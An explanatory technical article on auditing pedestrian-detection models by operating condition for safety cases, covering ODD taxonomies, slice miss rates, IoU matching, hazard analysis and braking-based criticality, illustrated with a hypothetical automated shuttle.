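# Auditing perception models by operating condition for use in safety cases

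## Background on perception models, operating conditions and safety cases

A perception model is trained to identify what is present, and where, from sensor data, usually camera images. Automated road vehicles depend on such models to find pedestrians, other vehicles, lanes and traffic signs, and engineers in rail and aviation are working out how to assure them for similar tasks. An audit by operating condition measures how often a model fails in each condition it has to work in, such as rain, dusk or a crowded crossing. It also searches for conditions in which the model fails much more often than its average score suggests. The findings become part of the evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

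In a hypothetical example, a small shuttle bus runs at low speed under an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task within the conditions its designers have set. The shuttle brakes when a camera-based detector reports a pedestrian in its path. If the detector misses somebody, the shuttle may not brake.

### What a detector outputs and how testers score it

A detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps for YOLO, an established detection algorithm. The algorithm divides the image into a grid of cells, and each cell predicts boxes around possible objects, along with their confidence scores and classes. Many of these boxes cover the same object, so the algorithm removes duplicates based on how much they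 overlap, and the rest of the vehicle's software receives only the remaining boxes.

A perception network learns what a pedestrian looks like from labelled images rather than from rules written by engineers, and engineers mostly cannot tell which features it has learned. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a safety concern in itself, because it leaves assessors with little more than statistical tests of a black box. The assessment therefore depends on which statistics the testers compute.

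A sample, the unit of scoring, is one pedestrian in one image. Human annotators mark every pedestrian beforehand, and the detector either returns a matching box for each one or misses it. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians the detector misses. Over a whole test set, it is the average of the miss rates for each group of pedestrians, weighted by group size. The example below compares a detector before and after retraining, using figures chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

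| Condition | Pedestrians in test set | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at night | 500 | 120 (24%) | 180 (36%) |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 380 (4%) | 285 (3%) |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 465 (4.65%) |

The detector misses 5% of pedestrians overall, but nearly one in four in one condition. The retrained model has a lower average miss rate, but its miss rate in rain at night is 50% higher than the original detector's. A developer who chose between the two by overall score would pick the model that is more dangerous in the rain.

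The same effect has been measured in medical imaging. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, re-examined a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It missed 1.9% of the 643 fractures in the test set but 10% of the 38 subtle ones. They also tested a model that detects collapsed lungs, using a score that is 1 for perfect separation of cases from non-cases and 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on patients without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

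An average can also mislead because it gives a pedestrian far down the road the same weight as one directly in front of the bumper, and a test set full of large, unobstructed pedestrians will make any detector look better than it is. Abrecht and colleagues therefore ask for safety-aware metrics and for separate results on chosen parts of the data.

### Operating conditions, slices and systematic weaknesses

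The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated system to operate. The car industry commonly accepts the definition in SAE J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE. Abrecht and colleagues quote that definition as including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The shuttle's ODD might include town streets, rain and darkness.

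For an audit, engineers break the ODD into dimensions and attributes. A dimension is one factor that varies, such as lighting, and an attribute is one value of that dimension, such as "dusk". Dimensions can describe the pedestrian as well as the scene, for example the colour of the clothing or how much of the body is hidden. A slice is the set of all test samples that share one attribute or a combination of attributes. For example, the rule "lighting is night and weather is rain" defines a slice. A slice's miss rate is the number of misses in it divided by the number of samples in it. In other work, "subgroup", "subpopulation" and "stratum" mean much the same as "slice".

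Combinations of attributes matter because the miss rate for a single attribute can hide a much higher rate for a combination. Suppose that the test set in the table contains 3,000 night-time pedestrians, and that before retraining the detector misses 4% of the 2,500 in dry weather, which is its ordinary rate, and 24% of the other 500. The miss rate for the whole "night" slice is then about 7%, which is only a little high.

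A systematic weakness is a describable slice on which the model fails clearly more often than it does overall. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that collecting all of a model's errors produces a group with a 100% error rate, but nothing can be learned from it. A developer can use a describable slice to decide which images to collect next, and an operator can use it to judge when to be careful.

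Whether a weakness matters depends on how the model is used. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes running slice discovery, an automated search for high-error slices, on an off-the-shelf image classifier. The resulting slices suggested that the classifier had trouble recognising racing cars and cars photographed from the inside. The article notes that a company building automated vehicles may not care much about car interiors, while a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a great deal about racing cars. In a safety audit, the operational design domain (ODD) determines which weaknesses matter.

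### From an operating condition to a risk

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), connects a model's weaknesses, such as a high miss rate on a slice, to harm on the road. It covers situations in which nothing has broken but some function is not good enough, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. In the standard's causal model, which Abrecht and colleagues adapt to neural networks, a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in a component. The component then produces an output insufficiency, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

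On the shuttle the chain could run as follows:

1. It is raining at night, and a person in a dark coat steps off the kerb (triggering condition).
2. The training data contained few such scenes, and the network never acquired features that separate a dark coat from wet asphalt (functional insufficiency).
3. The detector returns no box for the person (output insufficiency).
4. The shuttle keeps its speed (hazardous behaviour) and may hit the person.

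Safety engineers commonly express the resulting risk as exposure (how often the situation arises) multiplied by severity (how bad the outcome would be). A rare condition with deadly consequences can therefore carry as much risk as a frequent one with mild consequences, which is another reason to distrust an average that rare conditions barely affect.

The audit measures only the part of this chain from the condition to the missed detection. It doesn't measure how often it rains at night on the route, whether a second sensor picks up the person, or whether the shuttle could still stop in time, which depend on the route and the vehicle. Not every model error leads to a hazard. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, an unfamiliar road sign requires drivers to stop. If the model mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the vehicle still stops.

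American regulators are examining what may be a real instance of the chain. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance feature that a human is responsible for supervising, so it is not an ADS. By 22 March 2026 the agency had moved to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. That step means the agency has enough information to suspect a real and significant problem (Land Line, *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*), but it is not a finding of defect.

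Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine incidents, including one in which a pedestrian died. It quotes NHTSA as saying that the system "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility", or gave no alert until just before the crash. In some of the crashes, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA added that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so the number of failures in these conditions is uncertain.

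### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts that most safety cases share. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe on its route". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a table of test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, often through smaller claims.

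The top claim, that the shuttle is acceptably safe, depends partly on the claim that it stops for pedestrians in its path. That claim depends in turn on the claim that the detector's miss rate stays below a stated limit in every condition within the ODD. The audit's miss rates by slice are the evidence for this claim about the detector, and they support it if they are all below the limit. If the miss rate for rain at night is above the limit, the finding is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The claim about the detector is then false as written, the claim about stopping loses some of its support, and the top claim is in doubt until the developers repair the model, show that something else protects the pedestrian, or remove rain at night from the ODD.

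Lee and colleagues observe that safety arguments in traditional industries could rely on predictable components with precise specifications. A neural network has no such specification, and arguing that it is safe takes considerable work. Borg and colleagues built a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator and has a deliberately minimal ODD. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components, which calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence.

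### Description, coverage and performance

To say that a model works throughout its operational design domain (ODD) is to claim that the ODD is well described, that the test data cover it, and that the model performs across it. A test report can look reassuring when only the third claim has received any attention.

Describing the ODD is hard because experts usually write it early, before much data exists. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that the range of a single parameter may be obvious, but its interactions with others, especially when weather is involved, are almost impossible to define beforehand. They therefore derive the ODD from recorded data, which helps with interactions but still misses any condition that no one has recorded. The world also changes after an ODD is written. Electric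 scooters, for example, arrived after many detection datasets were complete, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a typical detector to label their riders as pedestrians.

A test set can never fully cover the ODD, because it is a finite sample from a practically unlimited variety of scenes. Sampling images in proportion to how often conditions occur on the road leaves rare conditions rare in the data too. An audit often needs more images of these conditions than ordinary driving would supply.

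If the shuttle's engineers never thought of low sun, no test image is labelled with it and the table of miss rates has no row for it, yet the table looks complete. If they listed low sun but the test set contains only four pedestrians in it, all detected, the table shows a miss rate of zero, which is almost useless because four examples are too few. The miss rate is informative about the model only when the condition is listed and the test set contains enough examples of it. Engineers can fix a missing condition by revising the description of operating conditions, and a shortage of examples by collecting more images. If the miss rate is well supported but too high, they need to change the model or the conditions of use. AMLAS reflects this division by requiring separate assurance arguments for the safety requirements, the data and the verification of the model.

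### Where the approach came from

The term ODD began in automated driving. Frameworks for describing an ODD appeared from 2018 onwards, and the international standard ISO 34503 followed in August 2023, according to the references in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since extended the term to any AI-based system.

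The practice of measuring performance within subgroups, not just on average, also has roots in fairness research and medical imaging. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a study of accuracy gaps in commercial gender classifiers across combinations of characteristics. A year later, in work on X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the problem of averages hiding weak subgroups "hidden stratification". They compared three ways of finding these subgroups: an expert can list and label them in advance, a reviewer can study the model's errors for patterns, or an algorithm can search for clusters of errors. Slice discovery grew out of the third approach. Domino, a slice discovery method from Stanford in 2022, recovered only 36% of 1,235 weak slices that its developers had deliberately planted in test models. Slices found in this way also often match no concept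 that a human expert would recognise.

Gannamaneni and colleagues, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, combined the two lines of work in 2025. Their method searches automatically, but only along dimensions that experts have chosen in advance, for instance from an ODD, so every weak slice comes with a description. PromptAttack, which Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues published in 2023, had already aligned a search with an ODD. It used artificially generated images, whereas the Fraunhofer method works on an existing test set.

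A search along fixed dimensions cannot find a weakness outside them, as Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues raised the same objection to expert lists in 2019, and it still applies in medical imaging. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the attributes developers have recorded, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) links some of them to properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains.

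## Choosing the operating conditions to audit

An audit begins with a list of dimensions, since it can't find weaknesses outside them. Engineers can start from published taxonomies, which cover roads, weather and traffic in detail, and then use a hazard analysis to add factors that interfere with a camera or make a particular person hard to see.

### The standard taxonomies

NHTSA based the American taxonomy, published in 2018, on a review of more than 50 sources from the car industry and other fields, according to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*. Khastgir (2020) wrote the British taxonomy, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, for the British Standards Institution (BSI). This specification, known as PAS 1883, had a steering group that included the Met Office, the mapping agency Ordnance Survey, an insurer, a county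 council and two developers of automated driving.

PAS 1883 contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), whose contents follow the British original closely and have the same three top-level classes. BSI withdrew the 2020 edition of PAS 1883 on 25 March 2025 and replaced it with a new edition, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), which is a guide to applying the international standard. The examples below come from the 2020 edition.

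| Class | What belongs in it | Examples of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place | Motorway, minor road, shared space; roundabout, crossroads; pedestrian crossing; wet or icy surface |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles in the air, light, radio connections | Rain, snow, wind; fog, dust, smoke; day, night, street lighting |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Density and type of traffic; the automated vehicle's own speed |

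Some of the attributes are numeric. Khastgir suggests classing rain as light below 2.5 millimetres per hour, moderate from 2.5 to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that. Developers may choose other bands, but they have to use millimetres per hour and state the period and area over which they measured. Rain can change within seconds and within tens of metres, so a roadside gauge that averages over a minute and a weather radar that averages over a map pixel may assign the rain around the same pedestrian to different bands.

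Lighting categories also have thresholds, with daytime above 2,000 lux of ambient light, night below 1 lux, and "low-ambient lighting" in between. The daytime attributes include the sun's height above the horizon and whether it is in front of the vehicle, behind it or to one side.

Whoever writes an ODD decides how detailed to make it, but if the ODD allows "rainfall" without qualification, it covers every intensity of rain, including cloudbursts. The draft international standard (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, whose ODD has to state the 2.5 mm/h limit. An auditor who finds only the word "rainfall" in an ODD should therefore ask for either test images from a cloudburst or a narrower ODD.

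### Writing an ODD for people and machines

The simplest ODD is a checklist with a row for each attribute, marked "yes" or "no". A checklist is quick to fill in but cannot express conditions that depend on each other. Khastgir gives the example of a system that may use motorways, except in rain. The checklist has a row for motorways and could have one for rain, but the exception has to be written out separately.

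Such dependencies change what the audit has to test. If the ODD rules out a combination, the audit can skip it. In another of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle can drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. It needs more room to stop from 70 mph in the dry than from 40 mph in the rain, so its detector has to find pedestrians further away in dry weather.

An ODD limit can fall in the middle of a band. For a trial in shared space at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, the Capri project allowed rain up to 10 mm/h, wind up to 15 m/s, light and moderate snow, and driving by day and night. The "heavy" rain band runs from 7.6 to 50 mm/h, so a single miss rate for heavy rain would mix rain that the trial allowed with much heavier rain that it excluded.

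People can easily read an ODD written in sentences, but test software needs a stricter format. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) turned the ISO taxonomy into code using Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template lists each attribute, its permitted values and sometimes a default, and an engineer fills it in for a particular vehicle. For example, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and defaults to 2.7, while direction of travel has no default, so the engineer must choose a value. The template also caps the speed limit at 30. When the researchers entered 31, the software did not produce an ODD and printed the rule that the value had broken. The software exports a valid ODD as a data file for test tools, and a further program can turn it into a tree diagram for human reviewers.

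Skoglund and colleagues rate their approach as only partly successful on readability and on managing safety requirements. Someone still has to translate the meaning of each taxonomy entry into code, and Pkl keeps no version history, so a team needs other tools to show who changed a limit and why.

ASAM (2025), an industry association that sets standards for automotive development and testing, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a common format for describing operating conditions, on 3 April 2025. Engineers build an OpenODD description from rules that include or exclude particular conditions. They can write it as a spreadsheet, as structured text or in a language that also describes test scenarios, and can convert it between these forms.

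Defining an ODD by what it includes gives a different result from defining it by what it excludes when nobody has thought about a condition. Skoglund and colleagues distinguish a restrictive ODD, which contains only the conditions engineers have specified, from a permissive one, which contains every condition they have not ruled out. If nobody mentioned hail, only the permissive ODD contains it. The difference may not matter on the road, because a vehicle that cannot detect hail will drive through it under either kind of ODD.

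Formal languages therefore help with consistency much more than with completeness. The Pkl template catches a speed limit of 31, but an ODD with no entry for sun glare passes every check. Defaults also need watching, because in the exported file a default that nobody considered looks the same as a value that an engineer chose.

### From the vehicle's ODD to the detector's conditions

The checklist for the Olympic Park trial has entries for cracks, potholes, ruts and swells in the road surface. Pedestrians appear only in the text version, which lists "vulnerable road users" as a permitted type of traffic. This is reasonable for an ODD, which describes where a vehicle may drive, because potholes affect vehicles. But potholes, lane width and the choice of positioning satellites have very little effect on whether a camera detects a person. The 2020 taxonomy has no entry for the colour of a person's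 coat, which may have a large effect.

Some conditions that can blind a camera may be hard to find in the PAS 1883 taxonomy. Fog, dust and glare were among the conditions behind NHTSA's investigation of Tesla. PAS 1883 has entries for fog and dust under particles in the air, but it mentions glare only in a comment on illumination. An engineer could partly reconstruct glare from the sun's height and position.

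Experts fill these gaps by hazard analysis, a systematic study of how a system could cause harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns against borrowing methods from hardware engineering. Failure modes and effects analysis, for example, examines a machine part by part and relies on known rates of random breakdown. Software instead fails whenever circumstances expose a flaw in its design. Khlaaf recommends starting with the harm the whole system could cause. For the shuttle, that means starting with a collision with a pedestrian and working back to the conditions in which the camera would have missed the person.

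A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the chemical industry, supplies prompts for this work. The team combines each part of a process with guide words such as "more", "less" and "part of", and asks what each deviation would do. CV-HAZOP, which Oliver Zendel and colleagues published in 2015, adapts the technique to computer vision. It follows the light from its source, through the air and off the object, into the camera and the algorithm. Applied to the shuttle, a few of the prompts might produce the following candidates:

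| Where | Guide word | What could happen | Candidate dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | More | Low sun shines straight into the lens | Position of the sun |
| Light source | Less | A street lamp has failed | Lighting |
| Air | Less (clear) | Rain blurs the outline of a person | Rain |
| Object | Part of | A parked van hides a person's legs | Occlusion |
| Object | Less (contrast) | A dark coat blends into wet asphalt | Clothing |
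| Camera | As well as | Dirt on the lens covers part of the image | Lens condition |

The table has two entries about the pedestrian and could have many more, such as height, posture, luggage or a wheelchair. An ontology, which here means a structured description of the kinds of things in a scene and their properties, organises such a list. In 2022, Herrmann and colleagues proposed ontologies for different traffic participants, for use in building automotive ODDs. Gannamaneni and colleagues drew on that work for the 2025 Fraunhofer audit method.

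The "ODD" in the Fraunhofer work describes pedestrians, with gender, age, occlusion and clothing colour as example dimensions. A reader who knows the term from ISO 34503 would expect rain, lighting and road types, and could easily mistake a good result on this "ODD" for evidence of how the model performs in different weather.

The difference also affects how operators and developers can address a weakness. An operator can keep the shuttle in the depot when it rains at night but can't stop the town's residents from wearing dark coats. If the detector often misses people in dark clothing, narrowing the ODD won't help, so the developer has to improve the model, add another sensor or make the shuttle drive more slowly. An audit needs both kinds of dimension and should record whether each one belongs to the vehicle's ODD or describes the person.

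### What makes a dimension usable

A good hazard analysis produces more candidate dimensions than any test set can support, so the team has to choose. A dimension is worth auditing if it plausibly affects safety, it can be measured, its boundaries are fixed, and the audit result would change what the developer or operator does.

A condition has a plausible effect on safety if an engineer can explain how it might cause the model to miss a person and so lead to harm. Dark clothing clearly qualifies because it reduces the contrast between a person and the road. Age also qualifies because children are smaller and less of them shows above a parked car, although height may then be the better dimension to record. Gender has no such obvious link to harm, but a team may still include it because a detector that protected women less well than men would be unacceptable whatever the cause.

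Many good candidate conditions have to be redefined so that they can be measured. The draft of ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for every attribute and makes whoever specifies the ODD responsible for providing it. Glare is difficult to measure directly because it depends on the camera as well as the sun. The sun's position relative to the lens is easier, since software can calculate it from the time, place and direction of travel. This is only a proxy for glare, because clouds or a building may block the sun, but two teams would calculate the same value.

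Boundaries divide a measurement, such as rainfall rate, into attributes. "Bad weather" has no boundaries, so two people can label the same image differently and both be right. They are much less likely to disagree about "rain of 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h". The team also has to set the boundaries before it sees the detector's results. Otherwise it could hide a weakness, perhaps unintentionally, by moving a boundary until enough easy cases dilute the hard ones.

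The audit should set separate condition boundaries around the edge of the ODD. The draft standard calls for tests inside the ODD, across its edge and beyond it. For a shuttle whose ODD stops at moderate rain, the audit should include some pedestrians in rain just above the 7.6 mm/h limit. The shuttle needs time to detect that the rain has become too heavy and to stop safely, and it must still detect pedestrians during that time.

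Finally, someone must be able to act on the result. For a dimension that belongs to the ODD, the team can restrict where or when the vehicle drives, but this works only if the vehicle can detect which condition it is in. ISO requires the system to monitor the values of its ODD attributes in close to real time, although a safety operator may do this during trials. A rule against driving in rain above 7.6 mm/h is little use on a shuttle that can't estimate how hard it is raining. For a dimension that describes the pedestrian, the team should be able to collect more images of such people or protect them in some other way.

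Every pedestrian should have exactly one attribute within each dimension, so that the slice counts add up to the total. If "wet" and "foggy" are two attributes of a single weather dimension, a pedestrian in wet fog is counted twice. Separate dimensions for rain and fog solve the problem.

### The shuttle's dimensions

Suppose the engineers of the hypothetical shuttle choose five dimensions. The rain bands in the table come from PAS 1883, and the other boundaries are made up for this example.

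| Dimension | Attributes | Boundaries | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Day, dusk, lit night | Above 2,000 lux; below 2,000 lux with the sun no more than 6° below the horizon; sun lower than that and street lamps on | ODD |
| Rain | None, light, moderate | No rain; below 2.5 mm/h; 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h | ODD |
| Road type | Street, junction, shared space | Areas marked on a map of the route | ODD |
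| Occlusion | None, partial, heavy | Less than 10% of the body hidden; 10% to 50%; more than 50% | Pedestrian |
| Clothing | Bright, dark | The largest visible garment, compared with a standard grey in daylight | Pedestrian |

Some of these boundaries deliberately depart from the taxonomy. Street lamps usually put more than 1 lux on the ground, so under the PAS 1883 thresholds a lit street at midnight counts as "low-ambient lighting", the same band as dusk. The two look quite different in camera images, because dusk light comes from the whole sky while lamplight falls in pools with dark gaps between them. Lux alone can't separate them, so the engineers also use the position of the sun. Their "dusk" category also includes dawn and very dark storms at noon.

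Road type combines two headings from PAS 1883, where shared space is a type of drivable area and junctions are a separate category. A junction of two minor roads would therefore have an attribute under both headings. The engineers avoid this overlap by marking each part of the route on a map as a street, a junction or shared space.

The engineers define the clothing dimension by the garment's actual colour, not by how it appears in the image. A white coat can look dark grey at night, so sorting by image brightness would largely repeat the lighting dimension. A drawback of their definition is that annotators will sometimes struggle to tell what colour a coat is.

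The table also shows that the engineers have excluded heavy rain and unlit roads at night from the ODD. The shuttle does not drive in those conditions, but nobody can exclude heavily occluded pedestrians in the same way.

Four dimensions have three attributes each and clothing has two, which gives 14 single attributes. To form pairs, the engineers combine each attribute with every attribute of the other dimensions. There are six ways to choose two of the four three-attribute dimensions, and each gives 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, for a total of 54. Clothing forms 2 × 3 = 6 pairs with each of the other four dimensions, which adds 24 and brings the total to 78. A full combination fixes all five dimensions, as in "dusk, light rain, junction, partial occlusion, dark clothing", and there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 of those.

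There are also 216 combinations of three attributes and 297 of four, so the engineers could examine 767 slices in total. The slices overlap heavily. Each pedestrian belongs to five single-attribute slices and ten pairs but to only one full combination. If 10,000 test pedestrians were spread evenly, each full combination would contain about 62. In practice, the rare combinations would contain far fewer.

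### Missing dimensions

The hazard analysis suggested low sun, but none of the five dimensions on the shuttle's list records it. On a bright winter afternoon, a person whom the camera can't see against the sun counts as "day, no rain, street, no occlusion, dark clothing", which looks like one of the easiest combinations. These misses would slightly raise that combination's miss rate, but nobody could tell from the audit that low sun was the cause.

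Suppose the team adds the dimension with two attributes, "low sun in front of the camera" and "no low sun in front of the camera". The shuttle then has 16 single attributes, 106 pairs and 324 full combinations. There is no low sun at night, so 54 of the full combinations can't occur, which leaves 270, up from 162. The same test set now has to fill many more slices. Lens dirt, fog, snow on the ground and the pedestrian's height would each multiply the number of combinations again, so a team can't protect itself by adding every dimension it can think of.

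The list of operating conditions can never be complete. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which describes the place where the system will actually run, and acknowledges that in all practical cases an ODD will not cover everything that can occur there. It therefore asks for an objective boundary between the two and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD. These measures help with heavy rain, which the shuttle can detect, but much less with a condition that nobody has described, because the vehicle has nothing to compare it with.

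Engineers can still make omissions less likely. They can go through the standard taxonomy and record why each entry is or isn't on the list. They can drive the shuttle's route at different hours and seasons and note anything that has no entry, such as a weekly market or a lawn sprinkler that sprays the lens. They can also read accident reports from other vehicles, such as those about glare. Once they have test results, they can check the missed pedestrians for features that no dimension describes. The draft ISO standard allows such additions, since under it the ODD may grow or shrink during development, and it calls for a justification of each new attribute. A developer who has kept these records still can't claim that the list is complete, but can show an assessor how the team searched and when it last found something new.

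Recorded data might seem to offer a way around the experts' blind spots. In the data-driven method of Christensen and colleagues, each recorded condition, say 2 mm/h of rain at 300 lux, becomes an anchor point. A mathematical function around the anchor gives nearby conditions an affinity close to 1 and distant ones an affinity close to 0. For a new condition x, the method combines the affinities to all N anchors:

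α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a condition has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors and none to the rest, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if this value reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using held-out data, after deciding how often the method may wrongly exclude a valid condition. They can also supply examples they know are outside the ODD. If the combined value for one of these is too high, the method shrinks the function that contributes most to it and repeats this step until every such example is safely outside.

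The advantage of the data-driven boundary is that it can fit irregularly shaped data. An expert who sets separate limits on rain and darkness allows the darkest permitted night in the heaviest permitted rain, even if no one has tested the vehicle in both together. The data-driven boundary would exclude that combination if the recordings contain nothing close to it. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on a real case from aviation.

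For auditing perception, the method is limited to continuous quantities such as rain intensity, so it does not suit road type or clothing. It also draws the ODD boundary without considering how often each condition occurred, although it keeps the count as evidence of coverage. A single drive in freezing fog can therefore extend the ODD as far as a hundred drives would, and being inside the boundary does not show that the detector works there.

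The method also cannot add parameters to the list. If the shuttle's engineers have not recorded the position of the sun, they have to return to hazard analysis, accident reports and the pedestrians that the detector missed to identify it as a parameter.

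## Defining a failure, setting limits and gathering test data

Engineers can use the list of dimensions to choose which pedestrians to compare, but they can't compute a miss rate until they have defined a miss. They also need a limit to judge the rate against and enough test images to make that judgement reliable. They should settle all of this, like the boundaries between attributes, before they see the detector's results.

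### What counts as a miss

A detector almost never draws the same box as a human annotator, so testers need a rule for deciding when two boxes refer to the same person. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Testers choose a threshold, often 0.5, and count the pedestrian as missed if none of the detector's boxes reaches it.

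The threshold is stricter for distant pedestrians. If a nearby pedestrian's annotated box is 50 pixels wide and the detector returns a box of the same size 4 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 46 of the 54 pixel columns they cover, for an IoU of 0.85. For a distant pedestrian in a box 10 pixels wide, the same error leaves 6 shared columns out of 14. That is an IoU of 0.43, which counts as a miss. At that distance, the error is about 20 centimetres on the street, which makes no difference to whether the shuttle should brake.

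Partly hidden people raise a similar problem. Some annotators draw a box around the whole body, including the part behind a parked van, while the detector may draw one around only the visible part. If more than half of the body is hidden, the IoU is below 0.5 even when the detector's box fits the visible part exactly. Every pedestrian in the shuttle's "heavy occlusion" category could then count as missed because of the drawing rule alone. The shuttle's annotators therefore draw boxes around only the visible part.

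Systems that locate objects in three dimensions often use the distance between centres instead of IoU. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 2 metres. They point out that an object 2.1 metres from its detection counts as missed, although a real vehicle might cope with the error. The unmatched detection also counts as a false alarm, so one misplaced box produces two errors.

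The shuttle ignores boxes whose confidence score is below a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. The engineers should test at the cut-off that the shuttle will use on the road, since the miss rate would be different at another setting. Kaul and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.1 to three detection systems, but warn that using the same cut-off doesn't make the comparison fair, because the systems calibrate their scores differently.

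False alarms can also cause harm. In one recording, a system reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues calculate that braking for it would have slowed the vehicle by about 26 km/h in total. On a shuttle, sudden braking can throw standing passengers to the floor.

False alarms are harder to audit by condition than misses, because a falsely detected pedestrian has no clothing or degree of occlusion to record. Gannamaneni and colleagues limited their search to misses for a related reason: to describe false alarms, they would have needed dimensions for almost every other object that can appear in a street. The shuttle's engineers can still count false alarms per hour of driving in each kind of lighting, rain and road. Without that count, a developer could lower the miss rate by lowering the cut-off, and nobody would notice the extra false alarms.

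### Which pedestrians matter

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates the problem with counting every missed road user equally. In one scene, a detector found five of nine road users and raised no false alarms, giving it a recall of 55.6% and a precision of 100%. The paper's proposed safety score was zero because one of the four missed road users was a cyclist whom a collision would probably have killed.

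Distance is the simplest guide to relevance. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) includes it in a criticality score for each missed object. However, distance alone ignores movement, as *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) notes, citing earlier research. For example, a parked shuttle poses no danger to a person 10 metres ahead of it.

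Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake. For a person standing still in its path, their equations reduce to:

braking needed = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, R is the distance to the person and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The table applies the formula to the shuttle at an assumed 5 m/s (18 km/h), with the severity bands that Kaul and colleagues use for missed objects.

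| Distance at which the shuttle first detects the person | Braking needed | Severity band |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.7 m/s² | Safe |
| 10 m | 1.5 m/s² | Safe |
| 5 m | 3.6 m/s² | Moderate |
| 3 m | 8.3 m/s² | Imminent |

At 10 m/s, the vehicle would need to brake at 2.9 m/s² from 20 metres away, more than four times the rate needed at 5 m/s. The test for a slow shuttle can therefore leave out distant pedestrians whom the test for a faster vehicle would have to include.

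On two public datasets of cars and trucks, Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors. This result depends heavily on which objects the researchers treat as possible collisions, so it doesn't justify discarding all of those errors. Their main filter, which keeps any object that could reach the vehicle's path with ordinary acceleration, kept 98% of the missed objects, while a stricter filter, based on the assumption that everyone continues on their present course, kept 2%. The main filter is too broad, since about 90% of the missed cases it rated critical in one dataset were off the vehicle's path, often by more than 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to pick out cases to examine and advise against using them for safety certification.

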